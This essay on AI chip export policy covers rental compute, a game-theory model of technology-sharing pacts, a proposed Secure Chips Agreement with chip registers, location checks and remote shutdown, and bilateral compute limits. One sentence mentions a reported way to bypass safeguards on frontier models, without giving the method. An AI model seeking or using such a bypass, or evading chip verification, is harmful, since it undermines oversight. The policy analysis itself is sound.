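The January rule also allows sales to Chinese buyers only if filling the orders doesn't use factory capacity that would otherwise have made similar or better chips for American customers (Federal Register, 2026). On those terms, Chinese buyers are likely to treat the chips as a windfall and keep looking for a domestic supply. In any case, the United States can't make China accept the chips. Beijing fears dependence and has already turned away most of the H200s.

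Tighter limits on chipmaking tools are meant to complement such sales, as Khan and Flynn proposed in 2020. This requires allies' cooperation, but American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* points out that American controls have been stricter than those of allies, which has let foreign companies fill the gap.

Beijing can also undo the combination of chip sales and tool controls by keeping foreign chips out. Domestic makers would then get their captive market back, and only the tool controls would still slow them down. Selling a country chips while denying it the tools to make them also makes it obvious that the seller wants it to stay dependent. A government that already fears dependence will probably respond by spending more on tools.

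### Renting out compute that can be withdrawn

A Chinese company that buys a chip can use it for years, even if relations between the two governments worsen, whereas a chip it rents in Malaysia can go to another customer the next month. In principle, the leading country can therefore allow more access through rental than through sales, because it can cut off a company that does something dangerous. A company with plenty of rented compute also has less need for Huawei's chips.

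The November rule could develop into a system like this. It requires licences for large rentals to Chinese companies, and officials will review applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). They could favour developers that test their models thoroughly. However, BIS presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting round existing restrictions, not as a way to reward careful developers.

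Renting out chips appeals to the leading country because it can easily withdraw access, but this worries the developers who rent them. A developer that might lose its chips in three months has good reason to start its biggest training run now, leave the testing for later and order domestic chips. Officials could reduce these pressures by issuing licences for a fixed term and cancelling them only for specified breaches, but the US government would then have less leverage in the next trade dispute.

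Access to finished models has the same weakness. American Action Forum says that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models because of their hacking abilities and a reported way to bypass their safeguards.

### The IAEA Solution

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper from July 2022, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager ask when a laggard would give up the most powerful AI in return for some of the leader's other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not making bombs. Stafford and Trager also worked on *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the model in which a laggard may gamble.

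In the model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has everyday benefits, which are larger if only one state has it. One discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, though nobody knows in advance which one. That discovery ends the race, and the winner gains from it in every later period while the loser is harmed.

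Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so a leader that is two discoveries ahead stays two ahead. If either state breaks the pact, cooperation ends for good.

No court can enforce this pact, so it lasts only if each state prefers it to a race. A laggard close behind may prefer to race because it has a fair chance of winning, and a leader far ahead may stop sharing because it expects to win anyway. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the laggard breaks the pact if it is only one discovery behind and the leader breaks it if the gap is three or more, so the pact holds only at a gap of two.

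This narrow range appears when research has moderate everyday benefits. If the benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without any deal. If they are very large, both states race however large the gap between them. It also helps if any one discovery is unlikely to be transformative AI, since the pact should then last a long time.

The stakes also have to be high. A leader with a lot to lose stays worried about being overtaken even when it is some way ahead, so it keeps sharing. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader refuses to share whatever the size of its lead. If the laggard's research carries a high enough risk of accidents, the leader will also keep sharing however far ahead it is, just to prevent that research.

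Stafford and Trager count a decision not to impose export controls as a way of sharing technology, so compute restrictions fit their model fairly well. In their example, a restriction makes the pact possible if it widens the gap from one discovery to two, but destroys it if it widens the gap from two to three. Nobody knows how many months of lead equal one "discovery", so the model can't show which case applies to the United States and China.

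Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge would work. The leader pulls further ahead while it pays, until it can stop paying without setting off a race. The laggard can foresee this, so it plans to leave the deal just before then. The leader can foresee that too, so it plans to stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning repeats back to the start, so the deal never holds. Sharing knowledge avoids this because the laggard always stays close enough to threaten a race. Sales of older chips fall in between, because they help the laggard keep up for a few years but don't teach it how to make the next generation.

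The pact can survive some secrecy. If the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, the pact may still hold when transformative AI is probably far off or accidents would be costly. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one on fixed dates, but that deal may collapse if the leader happens to have nothing new to share. Stafford and Trager test these two kinds of secrecy separately, while the American and Chinese governments would face both.

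China would also have to leave the most powerful AI to the United States, which is a lot to ask of a state that already suspects a plan to hold it back. The model doesn't include spending on safety either, so it shows when a pact could prevent a race but not how careful the winner would be.

### What Atoms for Peace left out

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. An earlier American programme, Atoms for Peace, offered much of the same help but required less restraint in return. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it to the United Nations in December 1953, and the United States then supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. Those countries had to promise to use these peacefully, but they didn't have to forgo building a bomb by other means. The Canadian reactor behind India's 1974 nuclear test used American heavy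 water, but India called the test a peaceful explosion and denied breaking any promise.

The NPT added a general promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of weapons technology. Many countries without the bomb objected to being permanently divided from those that had it, and some of them could have built one within a decade. The final text offered them the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. This fits the model, since the superpowers made concessions to countries that were close enough to building a bomb to pose a threat.

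Dane Swango, one of the scholars Stafford and Trager cite, rejects the idea that the NPT was such a bargain, and notes that the United States also shared nuclear technology with some countries that stayed outside the treaty. The effects of sharing are also disputed. Some studies find that countries given civil nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the NPT made a weapons programme less likely.

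Chips would suit this kind of bargain better than reactors in one respect: they are out of date within a few years, so a supplier can still put pressure on a buyer by stopping deliveries, whereas a reactor can run for decades after its supplier and owner fall out. But the NPT mainly restrained countries outside the superpowers' race, many of which had a superpower's protection. The superpowers kept adding warheads for most of the next two decades. China's position today is closer to the Soviet Union's than to that of the countries that gave up the bomb.

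### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, that would make access to chips depend on safety. An International AI Agency would set standards for frontier AI and check whether countries met them. Members of the treaty would not export large numbers of the best AI chips to any country that failed the check. A country that later met the standards could buy chips again, whereas China has no comparable route under current American rules.

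Belfield suggests four phases:

1. Every top AI chip gets a unique number, and a register tracks its owner. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start with.
2. Suppliers record who is responsible for each chip, and inspectors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build controls into new chips. One control would check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Another would slow the chip or shut it down unless it regularly received approval from outside.
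4. Members refuse the chips to countries that stay outside the agency.

Belfield and others estimate that the agreement would cover only about one in 400,000 chips made. Few companies would have to take part, because many steps in making the covered chips depend on one to three firms. By comparison, each sensitive nuclear product has between six and 59 manufacturers.

A country inside the agreement would have less reason to build its own chip industry, because good conduct would secure its supply, and less reason to hurry, because it could lose that supply by being careless. Both pressures would remain for countries outside the agreement, and Belfield thinks China would probably be one of them. He mentions China's objections to the chip controls and Western fears of Chinese spying. He also admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling, methods that need less compute, and domestic chip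 industries, but points out that the existing controls already do.

If China were invited to join, it would have to believe that passing an inspection would get it chips, even though Washington has changed its mind several times about allowing their sale. It would also have to fill its data centres with chips that a foreign authority might be able to switch off. Washington would have to believe that the inspectors had seen all the important data centres.

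The two sides could build trust in stages, for example by exchanging a small batch of chips for a first inspection, then more chips for wider access. Neither side would risk much at any one stage, but the process could take years. Belfield notes that the IAEA needed 13 years to agree its model for inspections.

### What third countries have done

Countries outside the American–Chinese rivalry have already faced several kinds of conditional access. The Carnegie Endowment says that if the United States exports large computing clusters widely, it could turn a race between two countries into one between three or four, with less room for testing, but that refusing to export them could drive buyers towards China. Saudi Arabia, for example, formed more joint ventures with Chinese companies such as Alibaba while it faced American restrictions, and it invested $400 million in the Chinese developer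 Zhipu.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to give advanced chips to destinations that accepted safety and security terms, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The rule gave most countries outside the 18 favoured partners a basic allocation equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, and they could get more through approved data-centre operators. BIS never enforced the rule, so it affected plans more than chip supplies.

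Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, were outside the favoured group, and the European Commission objected. Weeks later the Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, twice the basic allocation for a country like Poland. The Commission also had economic reasons for the plan, so the rule was at most part of the cause. Chatham House sees the growth of "sovereign AI" projects as a response to unpredictable American policy, and thinks like-minded states should spread their digital infrastructure among themselves. But European data centres that use Nvidia chips still depend on the United States for the next generation of chips.

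The rule left India outside the favoured group as well. At about the same time, the Indian company Reliance was reportedly planning a three-gigawatt data centre. By a rough calculation, 50,000 H100s need only about 70 megawatts, so a data centre that large would have required special approval. India's position has since improved. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* places India alongside European countries for purchases of sensitive American technology, and the November 2026 rule doesn't list it as a risky destination.

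Of the Gulf states, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gained the most from bargaining with the United States. In July 2026 the United States moved it into the same group as its close allies, partly because it had fought alongside America against Iran. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that Saudi Arabia doesn't have this status. The UAE's main AI company, G42, can buy chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). After that, it needs further permission from the US Bureau of Industry and Security unless it has become an American company, and the rule doesn't explain what that would involve. The UAE seems to have earned its access mainly through military support and trade, so other governments may conclude that pleasing Washington matters more than developing AI safely.

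**South-East Asia.** The November 2026 rule treats Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand as risky destinations. When considering licences for them, officials will take into account how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that both countries responded quickly. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials carry out checks, and Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply.

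The rule makes it harder for these countries to own their compute. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that it will affect telecoms companies, research institutes and sovereign AI projects that want their own chips. Those that rent from American cloud companies will be less affected. He expects the rule to delay new projects by months.

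Buying Chinese chips instead carries legal risks. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. China's commerce ministry replied that companies enforcing American restrictions on Huawei's chips might break Chinese law, as Okun and Viterale point out in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*.

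### Limits that bind both sides

The United States and China could also agree to limit themselves, for example by not training any model with more than a certain amount of compute until they had agreed how to test it. The country that was behind would have less reason to hurry because the leader could not extend its lead in the meantime. It might still want to make its own chips, since the agreement would not necessarily restore its access to Nvidia's.

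The two sides would find it hard to agree on the limit. Suppose the leader can put 16 units of compute into one training run and the laggard can put in one. If both freeze at their present level, the laggard accepts being permanently behind. If both accept a ceiling of four units, the leader gives up three quarters of what it could use, while the laggard can quadruple its compute before the ceiling affects it. Restrictions make agreement harder if they widen the gap, but they also give the leader something to trade. It could offer the laggard chips in return for accepting a lower ceiling.

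The largest training runs should be hard to hide. Belfield expects that by 2030 a single run could need tens of millions of H100s, or their equivalent, and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. The arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied partly on satellites because the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory. Satellites could also find very large data centres, though they couldn't show what the chips inside were doing. Belfield describes a method that would send a problem to randomly chosen chips and treat a late answer as a sign that they might be busy with an undeclared training run. This would test the chips without revealing what they were working on, but it couldn't reach chips that nobody had declared.

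A limit is useful only if each government believes that the other has no large hidden cluster. More efficient training methods, or methods that spread a training run over many small sites, would make that harder to believe. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1991 to cut their deployed warheads to about 6,000 each. With that many left, a few hidden warheads would have made little difference, whereas a single secret training run might be enough to win the AI race.
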